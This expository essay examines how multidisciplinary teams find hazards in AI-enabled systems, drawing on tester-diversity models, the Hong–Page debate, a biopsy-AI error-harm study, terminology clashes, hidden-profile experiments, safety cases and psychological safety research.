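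The paper also predicts a case in which mixing would not help. The testers were good at finding faults in the code that describes a train's route through sections of track. If half of all faults were of that kind, two testers would miss 19.2% and a mixed pair 19.4%. However, this prediction treats all faults within a class as equally hard to find, which Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge makes repeated use of one method look better than it is. The same calculation with their miss rates for individual faults gives about 23.4% for two testers and 19.5% for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair would probably still have been better.

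The experiment is only indirect evidence about professions. All the participants were computer science students, and they differed only in the task they had trained for. An engineer and a nurse have spent years learning to notice different things, so their miss rates could differ much more, but they could also differ less if experienced professionals have learned a good deal about each other's work. The figures for pairs are also calculations, and no pair actually worked together. Researchers could test this directly by planting known hazards in the description of an AI-enabled system, asking people from each profession to search alone, and comparing the results calculated from those searches with the results of real teams.

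### What happens after someone notices, and where nobody looks

In the model, a hazard is found once one person recognises it. In a real team, that person must also mention it, the others must understand it, and somebody must act on it. If each of these steps succeeded nine times in ten, the mixed pair in the example would deal with about 60% of the hazards instead of 82%. That is close to the 57.5% that two engineers find, and two engineers would probably lose fewer hazards to misunderstanding because they share a vocabulary. A mixed team can therefore lose most of its advantage if its members do not share what they know.

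Team members also influence each other's searches, whereas the formula assumes that they search separately. A clinician's remark about night shifts may prompt an engineer to think of a fault that neither would have found alone. A colleague who confidently declares a step safe can lead others to miss a hazard they would otherwise have found.

A team may also have no member who would recognise a certain kind of hazard. If a fifth of the hazards in the example were deliberate attacks, and neither the engineer nor the clinician thought about attackers, the pair would find 65.6% of the total. They could not detect this gap from their own results. The sepsis team had no nurse, so it may have missed hazards that arise at the bedside for the same reason.

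The choice of what to analyse can also affect which hazards are found. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who controls what in a system and examine how each action could become unsafe. The hazards it identified included doctors relying too heavily on the AI, doctors rejecting it out of aversion to algorithms, and unclear explanations. The analysis was deliberately limited to the interaction between doctor and AI, and excluded poor data, failures of the algorithm and problems with the imaging equipment. This division of work is sensible if someone else covers the excluded hazards, but a second analyst working within the same limits would leave them out too, whatever their profession.

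### Hong and Page's theorem and Thompson's objection

Advocates of mixed teams often rely on a broader mathematical claim. Hong and Page (2004) concluded in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that under certain conditions, a group picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers beats a group of the individually best ones. By diversity they mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Professional training produces similar differences. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, the claim has featured in a presentation to NASA and a brief to the US Supreme Court.

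In the theorem, each solver starts from some solution and improves it until stuck. Hong and Page assume that no solver makes a solution worse and that none reaches the best solution from every starting point. They also assume that wherever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it, and that only one solver has the best average performance. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

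| | Improvements the solver can make | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | a to b, c to d | 0.75 |
| Solver 2 | b to c | 0.6875 |
| Solver 3 | a to b | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but two copies of it starting at a both get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together go from a to b, then c, then d, so they always reach the best solution. The proof applies this idea to very large numbers of solvers. A big enough random group almost certainly contains every kind of solver, while the top performers in a much bigger pool are all copies of the best one.

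The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to this step in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), using an example in which each throw of a die selects one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly select every solver at least once. If the best fifty are instead chosen from 10,000 throws, they will all be copies of the same solver, and by assumption fifty copies achieve no more than one. So the theorem compares a group containing everybody with a single individual, and its assumptions already guarantee that the group will win. Thompson points out that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten people probably would not. She also shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the extra condition that no two solutions have equal value.

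Hong and Page also ran a simulation that does not depend on copies. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 on a circle, and each solver searched for high values by checking three fixed distances ahead. Groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53 on average, compared with 92.56 for the ten best. Thompson reproduced the effect but attributed it to randomness instead of diversity, because the groups she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group.

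The argument has continued. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but calls her discussion of randomness valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer measures of diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

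Thompson's objection to the theorem seems right for hiring or choosing a team, since no employer picks from thousands of identical applicants. The simulation is also weak evidence for multi-disciplinary safety teams. In one representative run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random lowered their ability very little. People from different professions differ far more than that in their ability to do each other's work. An intensive care nurse chosen at random to check a training pipeline would find almost nothing, however differently the nurse thinks.

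Romaniega's example is more useful than the theorem. Solver 3 also differs from solver 1 and has the same average as solver 2, but it adds nothing to solver 1 because the only improvement it can make is one that solver 1 already makes. Romaniega, who also proves a version without copies in which ability beats diversity, concludes that a group needs someone who can improve where the others fall short. The covariance model also supports choosing new members who are good at finding the hazards that existing members tend to miss, and coming from another department does not guarantee this ability.

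### Measured effects on groups and teams

Studies of working teams have mostly found that diversity has small average effects on performance. *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009) combined 39 studies covering 8,757 teams in real organisations. The direct effects were very small, both for task-related differences and for differences such as age or sex. These effects doubled or tripled once the researchers took account of the industry, the occupation and the team's circumstances.

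A newer and much larger meta-analysis, covering 615 reports and 2,638 effect sizes, found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity each had a positive average correlation with team performance, but below 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 means diversity accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Wallrich, one of the researchers, says in Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* that the relationship was more positive in creative work, innovation, and research and development. Difficulties with communication and cohesion may offset the benefits of diversity, which the article gives as a possible reason for the small average.

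These results make it hard to believe that mixing professions reliably produces a better team, but they are weaker evidence about hazard analysis. "Performance" in these studies covers many outcomes besides missed dangers, and although finding an unknown hazard is probably closer to research than to routine work, that is an inference. Measures of team diversity also don't record whether a team includes the profession the task requires. For example, a team with an engineer, an accountant and a lawyer may score high on job-related diversity but know nothing about ambulance calls.

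Problem-solving experiments can distinguish more precisely between the ways group members differ. In *DeliChess* (2026), people solved chess puzzles alone and then discussed them in groups. Groups gained more from discussion when their members' first solutions varied more in quality (a correlation of 0.295 on one measure). The number of different moves members first proposed had no detectable relationship with the gain (a correlation of 0.076). A group may need a member with a better answer more than it needs disagreement. *DeliChess* cautions that these correlations do not establish cause, and a chess move is easier to score than a safety concern.

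*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that when nobody started with the correct answer, groups improved more if their starting answers were more diverse. This was true of both human groups and groups of AI agents. Different starting points give a group more ways to correct a shared error. A safety team whose members all assume that an alert will work is in a similar position, although it has no answer key, unlike the groups in these experiments.

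### Counting errors and judging their consequences

So far every hazard has counted equally, but a safety team should rarely judge its work that way. Littlewood and colleagues give a second version of their model that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail. A safety team could weight hazards by expected harm in the same way. In the earlier example, where nine in ten hazards were technical, two engineers found more hazards than the mixed pair. But if the workflow hazards caused half of the harm, two engineers would leave 42.5% of the harm unaddressed, while the mixed pair would leave 18%.

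Setting such weights takes professional knowledge of its own, as a study of an AI for reading bowel biopsies shows. The tool, IGUANA, classifies images of tissue slides as normal or abnormal. Its developers intend it to report normal slides without a pathologist looking at them, so a disease could go untreated if the tool classifies an abnormal slide as normal. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined these false negatives among 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients in Coventry and Warwickshire.

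The researchers first counted 230 false negatives, then removed ten because those slides were actually normal or came from the small intestine, which the tool is not meant to assess. The remaining 220 were 4.4% of all slides and 10.4% of the abnormal ones, and they affected 7.9% of patient cases. An engineer could report these figures, but they don't show whether any patient would have been harmed.

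Two pathologists then reviewed the missed slides. They found one cancer, of a rare type, and many cases of inflammation and small polyps. They also explained the errors in ways an engineer could act on. In some slides the tool had detected a small abnormal area but classified the whole slide as normal because the rest of it was. It also missed granulomas, a type of inflammatory lump, which its developers had never trained it to detect.

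The clinical team reviewed each patient's history, endoscopy findings and other biopsies, then used a five-level scale from the Royal College of Pathologists to rate the harm the error would have caused. They could do this fully for 129 cases in which the tool had assessed every bowel biopsy from the examination.

| Harm if the error had happened in practice | Cases | Share of the 129 |
|---|---|---|
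| None | 114 | 88.4% |
| Minimal | 10 | 7.8% |
| Minor | 3 | 2.3% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.8% |
| Major | 1 | 0.8% |

The most common reasons an error caused no harm were that the tool had detected the disease in another biopsy from the same patient (40 instances) and that the missed abnormality was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed (39). The reviewers also rated each slide as if it were the patient's only one, and on that basis 57.1% of the errors would have caused some harm. The two ratings of the same errors differed because the patient-level review took account of the care around the tool.

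Evans and colleagues conclude that the tool may be more suitable for use than its error rate suggests. That is reasonable, but their summary applies the 88.4% to errors when it is a share of cases. Of the 177 missed slides in those cases, 150 (84.7%) would have caused no harm. The full review also left out 34 cases with usable records because the tool had not assessed all of their biopsies. Simon Graham, a co-author, also led the study that originally tested the tool.

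One case of major harm among 2,080 patients would amount to about 48 cases in a service that examined 100,000, although an estimate from a single case is very uncertain. Whether that rate is acceptable depends partly on how many serious diagnoses pathologists miss now, which the study did not measure.

The protection that the clinicians identified also depends on local practice. If a hospital took fewer biopsies per patient, an error in one would be more likely to cause harm, even though the tool was just as accurate on each slide. An engineer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the change. A clinician might know that fewer biopsies were being taken but not realise that this made the tool less safe, unless someone had told them which protective factors the original assessment relied on.

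## How one specialist's knowledge reaches the others

The engineer who monitors the biopsy tool and the clinician who knows that the hospital now takes fewer biopsies could work out together that the tool has become less safe. But one of them has to mention what they know, and the other has to see why it matters. Some people are afraid to speak up, but knowledge also gets lost between colleagues who are happy to share it. They may use the same word for different things without noticing, and in meetings they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

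### Words with several meanings

Some of the most common words in safety work have a different technical meaning in each profession. The table gives typical meanings, though usage also varies within a profession.

| Word | Machine-learning engineer | Clinician | Safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Scoring a model on held-back data, often to choose its settings | Showing that a test or tool works in real patients | Checking that the finished system does what its users need |
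| Risk | The model's average error on some data | A patient's chance of falling ill or dying | The likelihood of harm combined with its severity |
| Bias | A systematic error in the data or the model's output | A flaw in human judgement, such as clinging to a first diagnosis | A constant error in a sensor's readings |
| Safety | The model does not produce harmful output | The patient comes to no harm from their care | The risk is acceptable for a stated use |

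Suppose an engineer on the York sepsis project tells a consultant from another hospital, "We validated the model on 2,149 patients." The York team did try various training settings and keep those that scored best on the old records of 2,149 patients. Machine-learning engineers call such records validation data, and this tuning is what the engineer means. The consultant could easily think that doctors had used the model's advice for 2,149 patients and that it had worked. The York team ran no clinical trial, so its evidence was far weaker than that.

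Neither has a reason to ask questions, because the sentence makes sense to both. An unfamiliar term such as "reward function" would at least have prompted the consultant to ask what it meant. The misunderstanding may come to light only when they have to decide something, such as whether the hospital needs its own trial first. The engineer could have said, "We chose the settings that scored best on the old records of 2,149 patients, and no doctor has used the advice yet." This is longer, but it's hard to mistake for a report of a trial.

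### What developers and clinicians told interviewers

The same problem occurs in industry. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar and Lewis (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that put machine-learning products into use. Seventeen of them, from 13 organisations, described trouble caused by differing terminology. For example, data scientists may use "performance" to mean prediction accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. In an ambulance control room, an update that "improves performance" could therefore make the alerts more accurate but too slow to be useful.

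Other misunderstandings came from things nobody had said. In one organisation, the model builders and the product builders had different assumptions about the model's inputs and discovered this only late in the project. In another, several labelling companies received the same unclear specification and produced widely differing labels. Written descriptions of data were almost never enough for the model builders to understand it. One wanted to spend a week or two with someone who knew the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

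Some of these gaps affected what the organisation promised. One project manager wanted to claim that a product would have no false positives, and the data scientist had to explain that this was impossible. If a manager wrote that claim into a safety requirement, the rest of the team might plan as if false alarms would never happen.

The study shows that such problems are common, but not how often they lead to harm. The interviews covered product development in general, and the sample included 23 people in machine-learning roles, nine in software engineering and only two domain experts. Ten interviewees commented on a draft and generally agreed with it, which gives the interpretation some support.

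*How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) shows how much work an explanation can take. The researchers interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM over ten sessions, and examined slides and documents that some of them had made for client teams. The consultant spent two to three days on three slides about precision (the share of a model's positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). Afterwards, the clients understood both terms better but still couldn't see what the terms meant for their business.

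A good definition may therefore not be enough. In the Copenhagen trial, the alerts that call handlers saw had a precision of about 18%. A handler would learn more from hearing that over four in five alerts would be false alarms, and more still from an hour with a simulated screen. One of the IBM data scientists did something similar by using the clients' own term, "near match", and building the explanation around a case they already cared about.

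Domain experts also had to explain their work to the data scientists, and they did so through strategy consultants, who translated it. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. A go-between who knows both vocabularies is useful, but may leave out a detail that only a data scientist would recognise as important.

This small study covers only the developers' side at one company, where most of the researchers worked. The developers themselves judged which explanations had worked. A safety team would need a stricter test, such as asking the call handler to predict what the model will do on a bad phone line and comparing the answer with what the engineer expects.

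In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) compared data scientists' and clinicians' views on how far AI should take over six tasks in intensive care. They interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses, and surveyed 19 data scientists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's anonymous answers in between. The two groups agreed about most of the tasks but disagreed about diagnosis. 47% of the data scientists thought AI should not assist with diagnosis even if the technology allowed it, while all the clinicians thought it should, provided they kept the final decision.

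People on both sides of the question of using AI in diagnosis cited "bias". One data scientist wanted to keep AI out of diagnosis because the field was still struggling with bias in its algorithms, while one physician saw great potential for it because doctors have "all kinds of cognitive biases". The two could agree that bias in diagnosis was a serious problem and still disagree about whether to use AI.

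The groups also made wrong guesses about each other's work. Some data scientists expected AI to threaten doctors' professional identity, but no clinician raised this as a personal worry. One data scientist said patients would not die if automated monitoring of vital signs sometimes failed. A nurse said staff still had to check such systems, which doubled the effort and left less time for patients. A team that heard only from the data scientist could rate a failed monitor as a minor hazard and expect the system to save time that nurses would actually spend checking it.

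The survey percentages may be unreliable. The paper reports 19 experts and no dropouts, but in places it describes one expert as 9.1% of the group and two as 18.2%, which would be right for a group of 11. The data scientists and clinicians also answered different questions and never met. The study therefore identifies disagreements that a mixed team would probably run into, but it can't show how many a short conversation would settle.

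### Why meetings favour what everyone knows

A nurse could correct the data scientist's view of monitoring in one sentence, if the subject came up. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups combine knowledge that is spread among their members. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Of the 16 facts about each candidate, Candidate A had eight good and four bad, while B and C had four of each. The rest were neutral.

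In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. Each member had a different pair, so the group together still had all eight. The researchers also divided the bad points about the rivals, which made B look best to most members in one version and split them between B and C in another. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best option from their own facts alone. The researchers warned all the students that their colleagues might have facts they lacked.

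| | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided facts, most members favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided facts, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions, and support for A fell slightly. All seven groups that chose A despite having divided facts had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

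Stasser and Titus explain part of this by simple probability. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a group can neglect its members' special knowledge even if nobody is hiding anything. The other part is that people tend to remember and mention points in favour of what they already prefer. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided facts recalled more good points about the winner, most of which they had known before.

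Psychologists repeated this kind of experiment in dozens of studies over the next 25 years and generally found the same preference for shared facts. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about what all of them knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Mentioning a fact may still not be enough, because people who already have a favourite tend to give less weight to evidence against it.

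A meeting to decide whether to release an ambulance alert could easily go the same way. Everyone knows that the model scored well and that the launch is in two weeks. Only the data engineer knows that the test set contained few calls with bad reception. Only the call handler knows that the alert appears beneath the map on some screens, and only the human factors specialist knows that the night shift is short of staff. Each might think their own concern too small to delay the launch. Together, the concerns mean that during a night call with bad reception, the alert may fail to appear or may go unseen beneath the map, when the handler has least time to think.

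Such a meeting differs from the experiment, in which the students received their facts at random and had no reputation as experts. Everyone in a safety team knows who the call handler is and can ask them questions. A specialist may also know that nobody else has a certain piece of knowledge. The finding probably applies more to a decision about release than to a list of hazards, because a hazard can go on the list even if only one person mentions it. In a guideword analysis, the team asks about every step, even if nobody has a concern to raise, so the call handler doesn't have to interrupt a discussion about accuracy to talk about screens.

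*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of a 2004 review, reports that people mention more of what only they know if someone asks them beforehand to recall relevant information. A safety team can easily do this by having each member write down their concerns alone before the meeting. The summary also reports that groups share more information when their members disagree. Stasser and Titus had expected this too, but their groups that were split between B and C did no better than those that leaned towards B. Disagreement may help less if both sides are arguing for the wrong option.

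It also seems to help when team members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the correct suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When different members had critical clues, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. The researchers attribute this to the familiar groups pooling their information, while the strangers merely added up their separate opinions. The members of a safety team always have different clues, so this result favours teams whose members have worked together before.

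### One assumption in three documents

Written documents can supply some of what conversations leave out. One data scientist in Piorkowski and colleagues' study started a shared document after clients kept asking the same questions in meetings. The IBM teams also wrote down what they had learned about the clients' field and reviewed it with them, so the clients could correct it. Eight practitioners in Nahar and Lewis's study said that more formal requirements documents helped people understand each other. These are participants' opinions, and neither study measured whether the documents reduced errors.

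The documents have to suit readers from other professions. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends separate documents for the whole system, its subsystems and its components, all using terms that every role understands. It also suggests that machine-learning scientists should write about the system for everyone rather than for one another. For example, another engineer would understand a note that the model needs "the previous action" as an input, but a nurse would not know that this refers to the drug in the pump beside the bed.

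The sepsis project shows how a team could find such an assumption, because the York team drew a workflow diagram, tabulated hazards and built a safety case. To prevent sudden changes of dose, the engineers gave the model the change from the previous vasopressor dose. This works on a ward only if the recorded dose is the one the patient is actually receiving. An engineer working with a database may never think of this as an assumption, since the recorded dose is the only dose in the data. The published work does not discuss this assumption at length, and the following account of how a team might find it is hypothetical.

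The team first draws a diagram of the workflow, with an arrow showing where the model gets the patient's current dose. The engineer starts the arrow at the electronic record. A nurse points out that it should start at the pump, because in an emergency the nurses adjust the pump first and update the record when they have time. The engineer and the nurse discover that they meant different things by "current dose" without either needing to understand reinforcement learning.

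The team then applies guidewords to the step in which the nurse updates the record. "Late" produces this row of the hazard table:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the model | Possible harm | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record still shows no vasopressor, but the pump is delivering 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute | A recommendation of no vasopressor looks like no change | The dose drops from 0.786 to 0 in one step and blood pressure collapses | The doctor checks the pump before deciding |

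The diagram shows a delay, and the table links it to an injury. The engineer can see that the penalty for sudden changes does not help here, because the model compares its recommendation with the wrong starting dose. The consultant can question the safeguard, because a doctor prescribing from an office may not see the pump.

In the safety case, the team has to argue that the hazard is under control. It claims that the model does not recommend sudden changes from the dose the patient is receiving, and states the assumption that the record matches the pump to within, say, five minutes. The tests on the records of 2,160 patients can't support this assumption, because they treat the recorded doses as correct. To get evidence for it, the team would have to compare pump logs with the record on a real ward.

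Somebody who has never worked on a ward can now ask to see that comparison. If it shows delays of 40 minutes, the team can connect the pump directly to the model or have the system withhold its advice when the recorded dose is old. If the team hasn't made the comparison, anyone who reads the argument can see that it is missing.

The same assumption could also pass through all three documents unnoticed. The York team had no nurse, and the engineer's arrow from the record would have looked reasonable to the other members. The guideword "late" might then have led them to ask about slow computers instead of busy nurses. A neat diagram can make a guess look like a fact. The documents help people question an assumption only if someone who knows better sees them and understands that the team wants corrections.

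### When a safety case becomes paperwork or advocacy

A safety case is the most ambitious of these documents and the easiest to misuse. The people who write it usually want the system approved, and they start from the claim that it is safe. They then look for evidence to support that claim, much as the students in the experiment remembered the good points of the candidate they already preferred. The result can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true. A safety case can also become mere paperwork if a specialist writes it after the engineers have finished and nobody else reads it. The amount of evidence makes this more likely, since few clinicians will read dozens of items to find the one they could correct.

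The first complaint can be made even about careful work. The York team had not set an acceptable rate of sudden dose changes in advance, so it could decide after seeing the result that its modified model was good enough. But it also published the rates for the model and for the clinicians, so a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can say exactly where the argument fails.

The usual reply to the objection is that the team should write the safety case during design and let other people challenge it. If a claim fails during design, the team can still change the system. The engineers on the sepsis project changed their model after the original version failed the test, which would have been much harder once hospitals had installed it. If the team also writes down before the test what result would count as a failure, it can't quietly lower the standard later.

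In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose how this could work for current AI systems. Developers would start the safety case at design time, using the results of their risk assessment, and add evidence from testing and use. Government bodies or accredited third parties would check that the case was complete and its evidence authentic, and a registry would keep the approved versions. Lee and colleagues call the safety case a "shared artefact" because developers, regulators and auditors would all rely on it for different purposes. They illustrate the approach with an AI that evaluates government tenders. No one has yet measured whether the approach helps people find more hazards.

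Teams that lay out their safety cases in the same way may still use the same terms differently. Lee and colleagues observe that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. A software engineer might use the phrase for a system that keeps running after a fault, and a machine-learning engineer for a model that stays accurate in fog. Lee and colleagues offer a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, which should make safety cases easier to compare, but a team will still have to write out what each claim means for its own system.

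Continual updating is important because an assumption can become false after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model from another company, which may change it without notice. In their proposal, each new round of design or testing updates the safety case automatically. That would keep the evidence current, but it could remove some of the benefit described above. The nurse corrected the diagram because somebody showed it to her and asked her about it. If software fills in the new evidence and everyone assumes somebody else has read it, the safety case will no longer help anyone communicate.

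A team also needs more than permission to comment if it is to be open to challenge. One method is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group prefers. For a safety case, this person might argue that the record does not match the pump and that the doctor will not notice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups using this method made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, though the paper warns that the gain may be smaller when the best option is harder to see. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to put a decision into practice. The paper therefore recommends the method only for teams that already have a strong habit of constructive criticism.

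## Trust, openness and their measured effect on harm

Unlike a devil's advocate, most members of a safety team don't have the job of raising objections, so each time they notice something odd they have to decide whether to mention it. That decision depends partly on what they think of their colleagues and partly on how they expect them to react. Researchers have measured both, mostly in hospitals and companies, and some have studied whether more open teams do less harm.

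### Trust in competence, trust in motives, and psychological safety

Miles (2016), in *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams*, describes trust as resting on people's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity and benevolence are both matters of motive. A call handler may think the engineer who tested the ambulance alert is competent, but suspect that the engineer left out the worst results because the launch date is close. Another handler may trust the engineer's honesty but doubt that someone who has never worked in a control room can design a realistic test. Publishing all the results would help with the first handler's suspicion but do little for the second's doubt, which the engineer could address by letting handlers choose some of the test calls.

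Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a belief, shared by a team's members, that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". She means everyday risks, such as asking for help or admitting an error, which can make someone look incompetent.

Harvard's Amy Edmondson later distinguished psychological safety from trust. According to *Psychological Safety, Trust, and Learning in Organizations*, Psych Safety's summary of her argument, trust concerns whether others' future actions will serve one's interests, possibly over a long period, while psychological safety concerns whether they will give one the benefit of the doubt in the next few minutes. Trust also exists mainly between two people, whereas psychological safety belongs to the group. A nurse might therefore trust the skill and honesty of everyone in the room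 but still keep quiet because the last person who asked a basic question about the model got a sarcastic answer.

A close and friendly team isn't necessarily psychologically safe, since people who value the friendship may avoid disagreeing. Leaders of a psychologically safe team can still reject suggestions and deal with mistakes, according to an article from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health on work by Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey. In a safety team, the clinician must be free to say that the test is inadequate, and the engineer to reply that the clinician has misread it.

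### How a doubt reaches the team or stays private

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that the robotaxi company Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. Suppose an engineer at another company notices a similar gap in training a month before a launch but is not certain that it matters, because the car may handle long buses well.

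The engineer now has to weigh an immediate personal cost against a benefit that is uncertain and goes mostly to strangers. Raising the doubt might delay the launch, annoy a manager who decides on promotions, and turn out to be a false alarm. A rough way to write this is that the engineer speaks up if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the team will act on the doubt, b is how much the engineer values the harm that this would prevent, and c is the personal cost of speaking. If b is 100 and p is 0.1, the left side is 10. The engineer keeps quiet if c is 15 and speaks if c is 5. Psychological safety lowers c. A team that has a record of following up doubts raises p, which can have the same effect.

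Few people calculate like this. Edmondson describes their beliefs about the consequences of speaking up as tacit, meaning that they take them for granted. She quotes a nurse who said that mistakes with toxic drugs were serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" Both knew that drug errors were dangerous, but they disagreed about whether to mention one.

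The team's response then affects whether people speak up next time, including those who only watched. A colleague with a doubt about cyclists is more likely to raise it if the project manager thanks the engineer and asks how many buses the training data contain, but may wait for more evidence if the manager asks irritably why nobody mentioned this in the spring. People who stay silent also have little chance to learn that their fears are mistaken, as when a nurse never reports an error and so cannot discover that the new manager would have responded kindly.

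Members of a multi-disciplinary team face some extra barriers to speaking up. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, lists hierarchy, authoritarian leaders and unfamiliarity with the cases under discussion among such barriers. People spoke more easily in small teams and among colleagues they had known for a long time. A newly appointed nurse in a meeting about reward functions has none of these advantages. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others in an interdisciplinary team, and who had to compromise on analytical practices they thought important. Technical members of an AI project, as well as nurses, may therefore be silenced, depending on who holds the power.

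This may be one reason why mixed teams often disappoint. In slides published by Boston University (2023), Edmondson reports that among 62 drug-development teams, diverse teams did worse on average than homogeneous ones. She uses this result to argue for psychological safety in work across disciplines. The average alone doesn't prove that fear of speaking up was the cause, because the language problems that AI developers described in interviews could also have produced it.

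Even people who are not afraid may keep a problem to themselves. In a study with Edmondson, Anita Tucker observed 26 nurses in nine hospitals. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour, such as a missing supply or missing information. In 93% of cases, the nurse found a quick fix and carried on. In the other 7%, the nurse told someone who might have been able to prevent a recurrence, even if only in a brief mention. The nurses were experienced and worked in hospitals chosen for nursing excellence. They were busy, and they thought that solving problems alone was part of being good at the job. Similarly, if an AI alert freezes and a handler restarts the screen forty times in a month, the safety team may hear nothing about it, even if its meetings are friendly.

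### More reported errors on better-led wards

Edmondson came to this subject through an unexpected result in a study of whether hospital units with better leadership and working relationships made fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes how she compared eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 55% of those sent a questionnaire, rated their unit and its nurse manager.

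The units with better ratings had more detected errors. The correlation between detected errors and the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson's preferred explanation was that people in these units were more willing to let errors come to light. Sicker patients did not appear to account for the result, because the relationship became slightly stronger when she allowed for the severity of illness.

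Two further checks supported it. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Edmondson also sorted the errors by how they were discovered.

| Rating of the nurse manager | Correlation with all detected errors | With errors known only from voluntary reports | With errors that chart review also found |
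|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Setting direction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

Chart review showed a weaker link between better leadership and more errors than voluntary reports did, and that link could have been due to chance. If the better-led units had really made more errors, both methods should have shown the pattern about as clearly. With only eight units, however, the difference between the methods could also be due to chance. The correlations with more direct measures of willingness to report were in the expected direction (0.55 and 0.44) but were not statistically significant either. The study gives good reason to distrust error counts, but rather weak evidence about how much openness changes them.

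Edmondson wrote that the errors people made and the errors investigators detected were "confounded inextricably", and that she could not show that the open units made fewer errors. Her paper doesn't use the term "psychological safety", which she adopted in her later work on teams.

### Why a count of reports is a poor measure of safety

The difficulty is easy to see as a multiplication:

reports = errors made × share of errors that people report

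In a hypothetical hospital, staff on one ward make 20 errors a month and report 20% of them, so the hospital sees 4. Staff on a second ward make 10 and report 80%, so the hospital sees 8. A manager who sees only the reports will think the second ward is twice as dangerous, although it makes half as many errors. If the manager then reprimands the second ward, its staff have a reason to report less. Reported errors will fall, and the hospital will lose its best source of warnings.

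If reports of failed alerts from an AI-enabled system in an ambulance control room fall by half after an update, the update may have fixed the fault, or handlers may have given up reporting because nobody replied to them. Bonuses can make underreporting worse. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can unintentionally encourage them not to report. A supplier whose contract depends on a low incident count has the same incentive not to report.

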